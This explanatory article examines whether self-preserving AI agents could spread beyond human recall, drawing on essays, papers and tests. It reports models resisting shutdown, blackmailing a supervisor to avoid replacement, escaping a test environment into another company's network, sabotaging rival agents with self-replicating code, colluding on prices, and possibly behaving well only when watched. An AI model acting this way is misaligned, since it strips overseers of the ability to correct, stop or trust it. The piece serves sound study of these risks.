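# Could self-interested AI agents become too numerous for humans to contain or recall?

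## What does the claim say, and what must be true for it to hold?

An AI agent is an AI model inside software that lets it take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments, over many steps and with little supervision. Most current agents are built around a large language model (LLM), the kind of model that also powers chatbots. Software is easy to copy, so some researchers and policy analysts have begun to ask whether agents that act to keep themselves running could spread until people could no longer find and stop them all. The claim is that companies could no longer withdraw such agents after release, as they often do with faulty products.

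The idea has long appeared in fiction but is fairly new in policy. In September 2026, the Associated Press article *Worries About an AI Internet Takeover Gain New Urgency Among Doomsday Scenarios* reported that researchers increasingly find it plausible that AI could break away and pursue its own agenda. Weeks later, the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published *Sovereign Agents*, subtitled "The Pathway to Irreversible Loss of Control". The Euronews article *Beyond rogue AI, new 'sovereign agents' could evade every kill switch* (2026) summarized the concern as agents that never stop, rather than agents that go rogue on a single task.

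### What copying an agent involves

The core of an agent is a model, a file of numbers called weights that are set during training. A large model has billions or trillions of weights. The rest of the agent is ordinary software that connects the model to tools such as a web browser. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls this software "scaffolding". Each running copy of an agent is an instance, and the machine or rented server it runs on is its host. A single model can run as millions of instances at once.

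Anyone with a model's weights and enough hardware can run it. Many developers keep the weights on servers they control and sell access, so they can watch how customers use the model and cut them off. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and the developer cannot take them back. Weights can also be stolen or released by accident. *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (AI Frontiers) adds "self-exfiltration", in which a capable model sends its own weights to an outside machine.

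A copy of the weights has all the trained skills of the original as soon as it runs, and copying leaves the original intact. By contrast, a calf needs feed and many months of growth, and a factory needs parts and labour for every machine it builds. A model of a trillion numbers, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte, which a connection of ten gigabits per second can transfer in about 13 minutes. Removal is also different, because a copy at rest on a disk does nothing that anyone would notice, and a single forgotten copy is enough to start the whole population again.

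Running a copy of an agent costs more than making one. A computer worm can run on almost any machine it infects, but the largest models need specialised chips and a lot of electricity, together called compute. Someone has to pay for this compute, or the agent has to steal it.

### The argument in six steps

Laid out as premises and a conclusion, the claim is this:

1. Some agents become self-interested. They act to preserve themselves, their copies or their resources when this conflicts with what their operators want.
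2. Very many agents can run at once.
3. Self-interested agents can copy themselves to hosts that their developers do not control.
4. They can sustain themselves there, which means obtaining compute month after month.
5. They spread faster than people find and remove them.
6. Therefore recall fails: people try to stop all, or nearly all, of the copies and cannot.

The premise that agents are self-interested describes their behaviour and does not imply consciousness. An agent with the task of growing an investment account until 2030 has a reason to keep its server running, because it needs one to finish the task. Competition among agents may also favour those that keep themselves going. A person can also write survival into an agent's instructions. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which defines agents able to fund and relocate themselves, assumes that a developer chose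 the agents' goals, such as long-term survival or steady revenue.

People can do some of the copying as well. Anyone can put an open-weight model on a server that its developer will never see. The person who set up that copy can normally shut it down, so a downloaded model is not yet an agent that humans can't recall. But downloading does remove an obstacle, because an agent built on open weights doesn't need to break into its developer's storage to copy its weights.

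The premises about copying, upkeep and speed must all be true of the same agents. An agent that can copy itself but cannot pay for compute stops running when the bill is due. Even an agent that earns plenty of money can be stopped if it runs only on one hosting company's servers, because that company can close its account.

Agents would not need to spread quickly if nobody could remove their copies. A different paper also called *Sovereign Agents* (Hu and Rong, 2026) describes agents on decentralised infrastructure, meaning networks of computers that no single party runs. Such agents can inherit what Hu and Rong call "non-overrideability" from the network.

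### Why a large population is not enough

Forecasts of enormous numbers of agents are common, and they usually come from people who want to sell agents. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, expects hundreds of millions or billions, "more AI agents than there are people", as Fortune (2024) quoted him. The agents in such forecasts are products that manage customer relations, supply chains and tax filings. A company that runs a billion instances on its own servers controls the weights, the accounts and the power supply, so it could shut down every instance in an afternoon. Five thousand copies on servers that nobody has identified would be harder to shut down.

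The number of copies affects the outcome much less than how fast defenders remove copies and the survivors make new ones. If defenders remove 20% of the running copies each week and the survivors then add 10% to their number, the population shrinks by 12% a week, whatever its size. A thousand copies would disappear in about a year, and a billion in a little over three. If defenders instead remove 10% and the survivors add 20%, the population grows by 8% a week, and a hundred copies become a billion in about four years.

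These rates are invented, and they are based on defenders removing a fixed share of the copies. Defenders may instead be limited to a fixed number, in which case the size of the population could matter. A team that can clear 10,000 copies a week wipes out a small outbreak at once, but removes only 0.001% of a billion copies in a week. A population that gets large before anyone responds could therefore be safe from removal because of its size. Even then, the harm comes from copies that defenders struggle to reach, and a billion customer-service agents in their vendor's data centre are not hard to reach.

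### What "irreversible" can mean

*AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, defines loss of control as a state in which the human operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes. *Why Loss of Control Is Not Science Fiction*, from the Center for Humane Technology, also includes cases where people give up oversight because they trust the system too much, find it too complex or fear falling behind competitors.

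Technical irreversibility means that recall fails even though people try to carry it out. For example, a bookkeeping agent could copy itself to rented servers in thirty countries. Recall would be failing if police and hosting companies in all thirty worked together for a year to shut down the copies, but found as many running each month as the month before.

Practical irreversibility means that recall would work but is too disruptive or too contested for anyone to carry out. For example, a country's hospitals might order drugs and schedule staff through one vendor's agents, which the vendor can switch off with a single command. If regulators then discovered a serious fault, ministers might still refuse to order a shutdown because the hospitals had long since dismissed the people who did this work by hand.

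Legal disputes could have the same effect as cost. Several prominent figures, including Yoshua Bengio, worry that granting AI systems rights would outlaw an off-switch. Alexander and Simon (2026) reply in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* that US law would still allow suspending a system reversibly, with its weights and state stored, though permanent deletion might be harder to justify. This dispute is about whether using the switch is legal, so it arises even if the switch works perfectly.

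The two conditions overlap in some cases, because every copy runs on physical hardware. Suppose a few hundred copies hide among the customers of a large cloud company, which cannot tell them from legitimate users. The company could still stop them by cutting off every customer. A claim that recall is technically impossible therefore depends on what measures people would accept, and an argument that ignores this can make a very disruptive recall look impossible.

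The difficulty of a recall also depends on what people are trying to stop. Stopping one agent is usually easy. If a travel-booking agent starts buying tickets nobody asked for, its user can cancel the card and end the process. Stopping one model everywhere depends on who has the weights. If a developer finds a dangerous flaw in a closed model that 40,000 firms use, it can withdraw access in a day, but if people have downloaded the model two million times, the developer can only ask them to delete it. Stopping all AI deployment is a much larger task, and a political one. Suppose that, after a disaster, governments agree to halt all agents for ninety days. Even if every agent has a known owner and none resists, the halt could collapse because two countries keep their data centres running and the others refuse to fall behind.

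Evidence about one of these does not transfer easily to the others. A single lineage of copies could escape recall while people kept full control over every other AI system. People could also be unable to halt deployment even if no agent had ever copied itself.

### Ball's case that ownerless agents are inevitable

Dean Ball, a policy analyst and the lead writer of the White House's AI Action Plan, has made the strongest recent statement of the worry. In an earlier interview with Robert Wiblin, "rogue AI" was not his main concern. But in his essay *On the Loose*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation on September 1, 2026, he called agents without a human owner "inevitable" and apologised for not having written about them seriously enough before.

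Ball begins with an incident in which agents in an OpenAI testing environment exploited its weaknesses to reach the internet, then entered the networks of Hugging Face, another AI company, without any human's knowledge. Ball calls these agents rogue because nobody had authorised their actions, but not sovereign, because their weights stayed on OpenAI's hardware, which someone could have unplugged. The agents also did not copy their weights or look for other compute, which would have been rational if their objective had been to survive shutdown.

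Ball then gives reasons to expect agents that do take those steps. Customers pay for some of the necessary abilities, and others are likely by-products of making models more intelligent and better at long tasks. An agent with a distant objective may find it useful to protect its money, credentials and copies, whatever the objective is. Alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, might make one company's agents less prone to this, but nobody can impose it on every AI company. Agents might escape from a test or a commercial deployment, or someone might release them on purpose. Ball has met people, some of them well-resourced, who told him they intend to release swarms of such agents, either as performance art or because they believe mere computation can never be unsafe. He thinks a swarm that combined models from several developers and spread across dozens of cloud companies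 would be extremely difficult to dismantle.

Ball is more guarded about the consequences. He does not think human extinction is likely, though he grants that things could go "very, very poorly". He expects some ownerless agents to do useful, lawful work, and he opposes a complete ban because it would push those agents into crime. He prefers a system for identifying agents. He calls it "deeply unclear" how many ownerless agents there will be. Unlike nearly all other software, LLMs cost real money for each extra copy that runs, and Ball regards this cost as the only limit on replication that is intrinsic to the technology. If working alone turns out to be unprofitable, there will be comparatively few such agents.

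That last concession weakens the word "inevitable" more than Ball allows. He makes a good case that somebody will set such agents loose, because it takes only one determined person and no law stops everyone. But whether the agents last depends on whether they can earn more than they spend. Ball guesses that they would freelance at prices competition has driven down to about what they need to keep running, or turn to more profitable crime. A rich backer could cover an agent's bills for years, but would effectively be its owner, because the backer could stop paying.

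### Could people prevent such agents, or keep them rare?

Some researchers propose limiting the kinds of agents that developers build. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues that the risk to people rises as they hand more control to an agent, and that developers should therefore not build agents with complete control. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes measuring how rigid an agent's preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues its goals, using representation engineering, a technique that reads and adjusts patterns of activity inside a model. Regulators could then require tests and limit agency both in particular fields and overall, and insurers could charge more for agents with high scores.

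Measures like these could prevent accidents in which an agent gets out of a test environment or a company loses control of a commercial product. They would do little to stop Ball's performance artist, who can take an open-weight model and ignore the cap. In *Are We at War with AI Agent “Civilizations”?*, Cal Newport also disputes inevitability, objecting to OpenAI's presentation of the summer's hacking incidents as the unavoidable result of AI growing more powerful. If such incidents result more from how companies build and prompt their agents, companies can build and prompt them differently.

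The other hope is that self-sustaining agents will appear but stay rare. Qu and colleagues consider the reasons for expecting this and argue that none of them guarantees it. Operating costs may exceed earnings, which they accept helps explain why no fully self-sovereign agent exists yet. But an agent needs to be profitable only in some narrow line of work, or only some of the time. Developers may prefer agents they can control, but an agent that doesn't depend on any one platform can keep running after an account is suspended, which is worth money to whoever built it. Legal liability deters people whom a court can identify, but not someone who releases an agent anonymously. The control that cloud companies and governments have "affects prevalence, not existence", since agents can spread across providers and jurisdictions and hold their funds in cryptocurrency.

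The claim that agents could become too numerous to contain is mostly about how common they become. Ownerless agents could keep appearing, as new computer viruses do, and each outbreak could still end. Qu and colleagues argue that rare systems can have large effects, citing early malware, botnets (networks of hijacked computers) and blockchains. Those precedents are fair evidence that a few agents could do lasting damage, but they don't show whether defenders could keep the number small, which depends first on detecting the copies. Ritika Verma (2026) writes in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that AI companies moved quickly to lock their systems down after the breakouts of summer 2026, but that the ability to detect a loss of control has not kept pace with what the models can do.

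## Why would AI agents act in their own interest, and do they?

The argument that a recall could fail assumes that AI agents will act in their own interest. Most software does nothing to protect itself. A spreadsheet, for example, doesn't resist when its user closes it. People who expect AI agents to be different give three reasons: staying in operation helps with almost any goal, competition favors agents that last, and some people want self-interested agents and will build them.

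An AI agent may resist shutdown because it is trying to finish a task or because it has a drive to survive. Suppose an agent is halfway through translating a manual and blocks its operator's attempt to stop it. If it did so only to finish the translation, it would accept shutdown once the manual was done, or if the operator had made clear that stopping mattered more. An agent with a drive to survive would resist in both cases.

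Both agents count as self-interested because the term describes behaviour. But the persistent agent's operator can still stop it by changing its instructions. This difference shrinks when a task has no end, because the agent never reaches a point where its work is done and it could accept shutdown.

### Survival as a means to other goals

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro wrote in 2008 that AIs "will have a strong drive toward self-preservation" unless someone explicitly builds them otherwise (quoted in Boudry and Friederich, *The Selfish Machine?*). The philosopher Nick Bostrom later made this idea part of a general thesis, instrumental convergence, which Thorstad (2026) examines at length in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An instrumental goal is one that an agent pursues because it helps with something else. Bostrom's thesis is that a few instrumental goals improve an agent's chances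 of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. Self-preservation is the obvious candidate because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead" (quoted in Boudry 2025, *The Selfish Machine*).

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has turned this into a theorem about an agent with a shutdown button that somebody may press. The agent can leave the button alone, make a press less likely, or make it more likely. Its preferences are consistent, it plans by working backwards from what it expects to do later, and it cares only about what follows from interfering with the button, not about the interference itself. Under these assumptions, which don't include fear or instinct, an agent that prefers what it expects to happen if it keeps running will reliably act to prevent the press, and one that prefers what it expects after shutdown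 will reliably try to cause it.

One obvious assumption to question is that the agent is indifferent to tampering. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to. An agent could likewise prefer to keep working unless someone asks it to stop. Engineers can try to build such agents, but Thorstad finds that the proposed technical solutions to the shutdown problem make models markedly worse at their work.

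Thorstad also thinks the informal argument leaves out two steps. First, an agent won't necessarily pursue survival just because it would help with one goal. The agent may have other goals, such as respecting what people want, that can conflict with staying on, so its choice depends on how much weight each goal carries. Second, a catastrophe would be very bad for most human-friendly goals, so an agent that holds them has a reason to accept shutdown if its actions are about to cause one.

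The point about catastrophe matters less for recall than for human extinction, which is Thorstad's subject. Agents could be impossible to recall without causing a catastrophe, for instance if they only used stolen servers to sell cheap advertising copy. But the point about competing goals applies fully to recall. Bostrom's thesis gives good grounds for thinking that self-preservation would be *useful* to most agents. Whether a given agent acts on that depends on its training and instructions, and no general argument can settle it in advance.

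### Selection among competing variants

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, reaches a similar prediction without assuming that any agent reasons about its own survival. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for evolution by natural selection:

1. Variation: individuals differ in their traits.
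2. Retention: later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
3. Differential fitness: different variants spread at different rates.

None of these mentions genes. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers, which copied features from one another and gained or lost users. Eventually Internet Explorer died out and Chrome's rivals imitated Chrome.

AI agents easily meet the retention condition, because developers copy models, adjust them and reuse the methods that worked. They also meet the fitness condition, since customers adopt some agents more than others. Variation depends on more than the number of agents. *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes individual agents as "low variance". When 30 agents on the same model started work on a game at the same time, 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name. A million copies of one model with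 the same instructions would therefore differ too little for selection to have much effect. The variation has to come from differences in models, instructions and surrounding software, all of which are plentiful.

Hendrycks then argues that variants that are harder to remove would be more likely to spread. If a company has two AI assistants, one easy to switch off and the other so tied into daily operations that removing it would be disruptive, the company is more likely to drop the first. The second is then more likely to survive and serve as the model for later products. Hendrycks expects the same process to favour agents with weaker scruples. An agent with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one with the rule "don't break the law", and will sometimes do better. Hendrycks calls such traits selfish, meaning only that they spread an agent's information at others'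 expense, whether or not the agent intends this.

Selection favours the spread of a design, which can differ from the survival of one copy. Hendrycks points out that an agent might sacrifice itself for similar agents, as a worker bee does for its hive. This could complicate recall, because a line of agents could last for years even if every copy shut down when asked, provided that enough new copies had started elsewhere.

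### The Price equation and a worked example

Hendrycks supports the argument with the Price equation, a formula from 1970 for how the average of a trait changes in any population. In its standard form, as in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation* (2012), it reads:

w̄ Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is how much of the trait an individual has, z̄ is the population average, and Δz̄ is the change in that average over one period. The letter w stands for fitness, which for an agent means the number of copies it leaves in the next period, counting itself if it is still running. The average fitness is w̄.

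Cov(w, z), the covariance between fitness and the trait, is the effect of selection. It is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative if they leave fewer. E(w Δz) is the effect of transmission. It is the average difference in the trait between an agent and its copies, weighted by how many copies each agent leaves, and it is zero if every copy is exactly like its original.

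The equation simplifies when each agent either has the trait or lacks it. Then z is 1 or 0, and z̄ is the share of the population with the trait, which *The Price equation program* (2018) writes as p̄. Suppose 1% of agents are persistent, meaning they tend to keep themselves running. Each persistent agent leaves 1.1 copies per period on average, and each ordinary agent leaves 1. Copies are exact, so the transmission term is zero.

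The covariance is 0.1 × p × (1 − p), where p is the persistent share. When p is 0.01, the covariance is 0.00099. Dividing by the average fitness of 1.001 gives a rise of about 0.1 percentage points, so the persistent share is 1.1% after one period, a change too small to notice. But the ratio of persistent to ordinary agents grows by 10% every period, from 1 to 99 at the start to 1 to 1 after about 48 periods. By then the share is rising by 2.4 percentage points per period, because the covariance is largest when the population is evenly split.

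If operators delete 20% of the persistent copies each period, each persistent agent leaves 1.1 × 0.8 = 0.88 copies, fewer than an ordinary agent. The covariance turns negative and the persistent share falls from 1% to 0.88% in the first period and to about one agent in 46,000 after 48 periods. At a deletion rate of about 9%, the persistent share would stay constant.

| What operators delete each period | Growth of persistent agents relative to ordinary ones | Persistent share after 48 periods |
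|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +10% | 49% |
| 5% of persistent agents | +4.5% | 8% |
| 20% of persistent agents | −12% | 0.002% |
| 20% of all agents, without distinction | +10% | 49% |

Deleting agents indiscriminately shrinks the population but doesn't change the share that are persistent. To reduce that share, operators have to identify the persistent agents. This could be difficult, because agents with a stronger tendency to stay in operation may also be harder to delete. The example treats the copying advantage and the deletion rate as independent, but in practice they would probably be correlated.

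Operators can also reduce the persistent share through retraining, which changes the transmission term. If developers retrain agents so that a fifth of the copies of persistent agents lose the trait, the term is −0.0022 in the first period. This is more than twice the size of the selection effect, so the persistent share shrinks even if nobody deletes any agents. Animal breeders can't remove a trait from the next generation this way.

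### What changes when people do the selecting

The economist Tyler Cowen wants much more of this kind of arithmetic. In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, he complains that Hendrycks reaches extreme conclusions through a string of verbal arguments, even though evolutionary biology and economics are full of formal models. He wants any such model to include two things. First, people will, at least early on, copy and recommend the AIs that please them. Few people look for ruthlessness when they hire an assistant, so they have little reason to look for it in an agent. Second, people can set terms for AIs as they do for employees, and can stop investing in agents that shirk.

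The deletion rate in the worked example is a crude version of Cowen's first request. It shows that human choice can reverse the result, but whether it does will depend on customers being able to see the trait they would want to avoid. The second request is harder to meet if agents cooperate against the people who set the terms. When Anthropic put between three and eight agents into a pricing game, each with instructions to maximise its own profit, those with a private channel had agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Agents without any direct channel still matched one another's prices to the penny. Customers therefore may not be able to rely on competition between agents to keep them honest.

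Boudry and Friederich make a more basic objection. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dog breeding does too, and it has produced many meek, obedient animals because breeders kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing. The usual test of domestication is who controls reproduction, and by that test today's AI is thoroughly domesticated. OpenAI's staff decided to build and release GPT-5; it did not evolve from GPT-4 through competition in the wild. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks defines natural selection broadly enough to include this kind of choice, then draws conclusions that hold only when selection is blind.

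Hendrycks anticipated part of this in an appendix. He argues that competition often keeps people from making the choices about AI that they would ideally want. A company that breeds selfishness out of its agents may have a weaker product and lose to a company that doesn't. By the time anyone wants to select against a trait, the agents may be too deeply embedded to replace. Hendrycks writes that dismissing natural selection would require showing that it won't occur or that it will be weak, which means slow adaptation, few different agents and little competition.

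Boudry and Friederich reply that fierce competition between companies doesn't make their products aggressive. Boudry points to airlines, which compete hard and have become much safer because passengers care about safety. This is a fair answer to the idea that markets always reward danger, but it is less convincing for the trait that matters most here, an agent's ability to make itself difficult to replace. Passengers hear about plane crashes and know which airline to avoid. An agent that is difficult to replace may look like a very good product, and its customer may discover the problem only when they try to switch.

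An agent might also understand what its developers are selecting for and behave well until it is released. Boudry and Friederich agree that a selfish agent would do this, but say the argument is circular because it assumes the selfishness that selection was supposed to explain. They are right about selection. But instrumental convergence, which they leave outside the scope of their paper, could produce that initial selfishness, and selection could then preserve it.

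Boudry and Friederich's argument is, on the whole, the stronger one for agents that run on a vendor's servers. But they concede that AI systems would "go feral" if they began copying themselves without human supervision, and they agree with Hendrycks that this could be very dangerous. That concession matters more for recall. Selection is therefore a poor explanation of how agents would first escape human control, but a much better one of what might happen to them afterwards. Even then, selection would need variation, and digital copying is close to perfect. Most computer viruses spread without changing at all. Escaped agents would vary if they modified themselves, but Boudry and Friederich suspect that intelligent agents would plan such changes, in which case the process would again not be blind.

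### Does intelligence bring a will to survive?

Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun argued in 2019 that people who fear AI are projecting human traits onto it. Animals have a survival instinct because those without one left fewer descendants. AI systems did not evolve this way, so "intelligence and survival are decoupled" (LeCun, quoted by Boudry), and intelligence can serve whatever goals people give it.

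Omohundro's argument offers an answer to LeCun's, since an agent without any survival instinct can still work out that it needs to be running to finish its job. LeCun's argument also overlooks that current models could pick up self-preserving behaviour without natural selection, because they learn from an enormous amount of writing by people, who have a survival instinct and often write about it. Fortune (2026) reported that models acted to preserve one another in tests by University of California researchers. The researchers suggested that the models might be imitating a human impulse to protect loved ones, or even strangers.

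LeCun is probably right that intelligence alone doesn't produce a wish to survive. But if an AI can pursue whatever goals people give it, someone can give it the goal of surviving.

### Agents that people build to last

This last route doesn't depend on any theory of how goals arise. A person instructs an agent to stay in operation, obtain money and keep backups, and a capable agent follows those instructions. The objections to the other two routes, that AI lacks an evolutionary history and that most customers prefer obedient agents, don't apply if one developer wants something else.

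Some people do want something else. Some of Ball's acquaintances, for example, plan to release swarms of agents. Hendrycks collects statements by prominent people in technology who regard AI as humanity's successor. The physicist Max Tegmark described the Google co-founder Larry Page as believing that the outcome would almost certainly be good if people let digital minds go free. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber has said that humans "will not remain the crown of creation" and that this is fine. Hendrycks thinks these people confuse evolution with progress. None of them has announced plans to release ownerless agents, and holding a philosophical view about the distant future is very different from paying for the servers to run them. But such views make it more likely that someone will release ownerless agents.

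Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, thinks people may deliberately release AI worms, or weapons that spread and are built from open-weight models, before any model copies itself out of a laboratory. If that is right, people will have made the first self-interested agents that way on purpose, and we will learn little about them from evidence of how commercial models behave spontaneously. That evidence is more useful for judging how likely agents are to become self-interested when nobody wants them to.

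### Shutdown tests: persistence at a task

The most widely discussed evidence comes from Palisade's 2025 tests. According to Thorstad, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues asked thirteen leading models to work through a list of maths problems. Each model ran a command to get the next problem. Partway through, the model received a message that running the command again would shut it down. The researchers counted the model as resisting if it still answered later problems.

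OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, the most capable models in the group, resisted shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. Thorstad doesn't find this surprising, since the models had a task to complete and no reason to think that the shutdown served any purpose beyond interrupting it. The researchers then added an instruction to comply with shutdown. Resistance dropped to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. When told to allow shutdown even if this interfered with its task, Grok 4 still resisted 67% of the time. Its resistance fell to 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over everything else.

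Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. They repeated the test with their own wording on three models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini. Their instructions gave shutdown priority and explained how to comply, which was to run the command again. None of the models then resisted, even when told that the shutdown would wipe them and make way for a newer system, which is when a survival drive should be easiest to see. In another version, the shutdown request came only after the model had submitted its answers, and all three models complied every time.

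These results fit persistence at a task much better than a drive to survive. Palisade Research interprets them similarly, writing that models resisted in order to continue pursuing their goals and that current training methods seem to produce models that "go hard" at tasks. In an earlier Palisade experiment, OpenAI's o1 model tried to beat Stockfish, a very strong chess program, by tampering with the game, even though o1's own survival wasn't at stake.

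The models in the original test protected themselves for the sake of whatever else they were doing, as Omohundro and Bostrom had predicted agents would. That prediction never depended on a drive to survive, so people go too far when they take the DeepMind reply to mean that there was nothing to worry about. The DeepMind researchers did find, encouragingly, that a clear instruction overrides the behaviour, at least in those models and in that setting.

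How useful that finding is depends on who gives the instructions. A company that wants to be able to stop its agents can tell them to allow shutdown and test whether they do, but someone who wants an unstoppable agent can tell it to resist, and an obedient agent will. An instruction to allow shutdown is also less reliable on long tasks, because the operator can't foresee every situation in which it might seem to conflict with the job.

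### Blackmail tests: a less clear case

In the same year Anthropic published a study of what it calls agentic misalignment. VentureBeat quotes co-author Benjamin Wright describing this as a model independently choosing harmful actions to achieve its goals. The study followed an incident in Anthropic's testing. Researchers had given Claude Opus 4 fictional emails from which it could infer that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

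The larger study gave 16 models from several companies access to a fictional firm's email and let them act on their own. In one scenario, the models learned of an executive's affair and of a plan to replace them with another AI system. iAfrica lists blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4, 95% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and 79% for DeepSeek's R1. The researchers also built an extreme scenario in which a model could avoid replacement by letting a person die. According to Lawfare, only Claude Sonnet 3.7 accepted its replacement every time.

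In these scenarios, the model usually had a goal that conflicted with the company's plans and also faced replacement. To isolate the effect of replacement, the researchers ran a version in which the model had no explicit goal and the new system would have the same priorities. Most models still resorted to blackmail. This is harder to explain as persistence at a task, because the work would have continued without them.

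The blackmail experiments are still weak evidence for a drive to survive. Some models reasoned that they had served the company well, so removing them must be bad for it. Others doubted the claim that the new system had the same priorities. A few went straight to self-preservation. In one run quoted by Lawfare, the private reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 began from the "imminent threat of termination to my existence". Anthropic suspected a mixture of causes. The scenarios were also artificial, with blackmail set up as a last resort, and Anthropic knew of no such case in real use at the time.

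The behaviour was fairly easy to train away, at least as far as this test can measure. Every Claude model since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the test, The Next Web (2026) reports. Anthropic did this partly by writing stories in which AI characters face the same kind of pressure, choose differently and explain why. Its technical account describes three kinds of training that each helped: documents about the values it wants Claude to have, good answers to difficult questions, and practice in a wide range of simulated tasks. Most of these experiments used models whose main training had finished before the blackmail study came out, so that training could not have included descriptions of the test.

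Stories helped remove the behaviour, which suggests that stories may also have helped cause it. A model trained on a lot of fiction about threatened machines, when given a scene with a threatened machine and a guilty executive, may continue it as such stories usually do. The blackmail would then be a kind of imitation of self-preservation. It could still do harm, but it should respond to different training, and it seems to have done so.

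In terms of the Price equation, Anthropic changed the transmission term, removing the trait from the next generation of models in one step. Only a developer can do this, and only for its own models. Models already downloaded keep their tendencies. Relying on the score of zero is also problematic. Palisade Research warns that as models get better at recognising tests, good behaviour becomes a less reliable sign of what drives them, since a model may behave well because it shares its developers' values or because it knows someone is checking.

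The University of California tests of April 2026 further complicate the idea of self-interest. According to Fortune, the models' protective behaviour increased when they knew of other models in the scenario. The researchers wondered whether the cause was a general aversion to harming other agents or "something resembling AI solidarity". The cause hardly matters for a recall, because agents that protect one another's copies are harder to remove than agents that protect only themselves. Agents could protect one another in this way even if none of them cared about its own survival.

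### Agents that disabled one another

In August 2026 Anthropic published tests in which agents came into conflict with other agents, an experiment prompted by similar events in real use. Researchers started three copies of the same Claude model, each on its own virtual machine, and asked each to rewrite a program on a shared fourth machine. Each copy had instructions to use a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The researchers watched for four hours and repeated the test 120 times for each model.

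All the models tested soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to protect their own work and sabotage the others', shutting down one another's programs and locking one another out of the shared machine. Anthropic describes some of the code they wrote as self-replicating malware. Nobody had asked the models to do any of this, and only the choice of a programming language was at stake.

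Outcomes varied widely between models. Most runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one agent forcing the others out or never reached a settlement, while 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In many of the peaceful runs, the agents apologised in written notes, cleaned up the harmful code and asked for a human to step in. The more capable models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, still often locked the other agents out before making peace, and Anthropic concludes that skill at a task and willingness to cooperate are separate qualities.

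This is another clear example of persistence at a task. The agents defended their programs and their access because they needed both to finish the job. An agent with a strong drive to survive would have had little reason to give up its access, but in nearly all the Mythos 5 runs the agents stood down or reached some other agreement. The agents that broke out of OpenAI's testing environment also fit this pattern, since they made no attempt to copy themselves.

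Even so, the experiment supports part of the case for concern. Three ordinary work assignments that happened to conflict were enough to set off self-protective behaviour that would make an agent harder to remove. Some of the truces also led agents to abandon what their users had asked for. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed among themselves to hold a performance contest between the three languages, and the losers handed the program over to the winner.

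## How many AI agents could there be, and does outnumbering humans matter?

Estimates of how many AI agents there could be vary widely, and much of the disagreement is about what to count. Anthropic's tests of conflict between agents involved three at a time, while forecasts for the whole economy usually start at a billion. Rohit Krishnan, an investor and engineer quoted in Axios' *The bot population bomb*, thinks the world will get to a trillion "very quickly" once people use agents "in any meaningful sense". By some estimates, though, current hardware could support about seven million AI workers.

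### Four ways to count agents

Suppose an insurance company sets up 200 claims agents, one for each branch. Its software inventory lists 200 registered agents, even at night when none are running. At ten in the morning it might have 1,500 running instances, because one agent can handle several claims at once. By evening the agents have finished 12,000 sessions, each a single job from start to finish. If that work would have taken 90 people all day, the company could also report 90 human-equivalent workers.

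Running instances matter most for a recall, because they are what somebody has to stop, but they are hard to count. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes how a coding session launches bursts of short-lived sub-agents, so the number of instances can change from minute to minute. Sessions also differ enormously in size, and even a request to fix a typo counts as one. By May 2026, about a quarter of sampled individual users of OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had made at least one request that would take a person more than eight hours, according to the company's *How agents are transforming work*.

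### Where the forecasts of a billion come from

The newsletter Agent Economy Daily (2026) attributes a projection of over a billion working agents by the end of 2026 to IBM and Salesforce, which both sell agents. Rezolve Ai, another vendor, concedes in *One billion AI agents by 2026* that none of the reports it cites projects that number "with strong empirical backing".

The market research firm IDC, which advises technology vendors, forecasts in *Agent Adoption* (2025) that more than a billion agents will be active by 2029. That is 40 times as many as in 2025, which implies about 25 million in 2025. IDC expects the billion agents to use 3.7 trillion tokens a day, or 3,700 each. Tokens are the pieces of text, usually a little shorter than a word, that language models read and write. A model writing 35 tokens a second would produce 3,700 in under two minutes. If the work arrived evenly through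 the day, about 1.2 million running instances could do all of it.

IDC labels its figure "TeraTokens/Calls", so it may not count only tokens. It is also strangely low. *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, cites an estimate that providers already process 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter. Per day, that is about 120 times IDC's figure for 2029. Either IDC has badly underestimated token use, or its billion agents will be idle nearly all the time.

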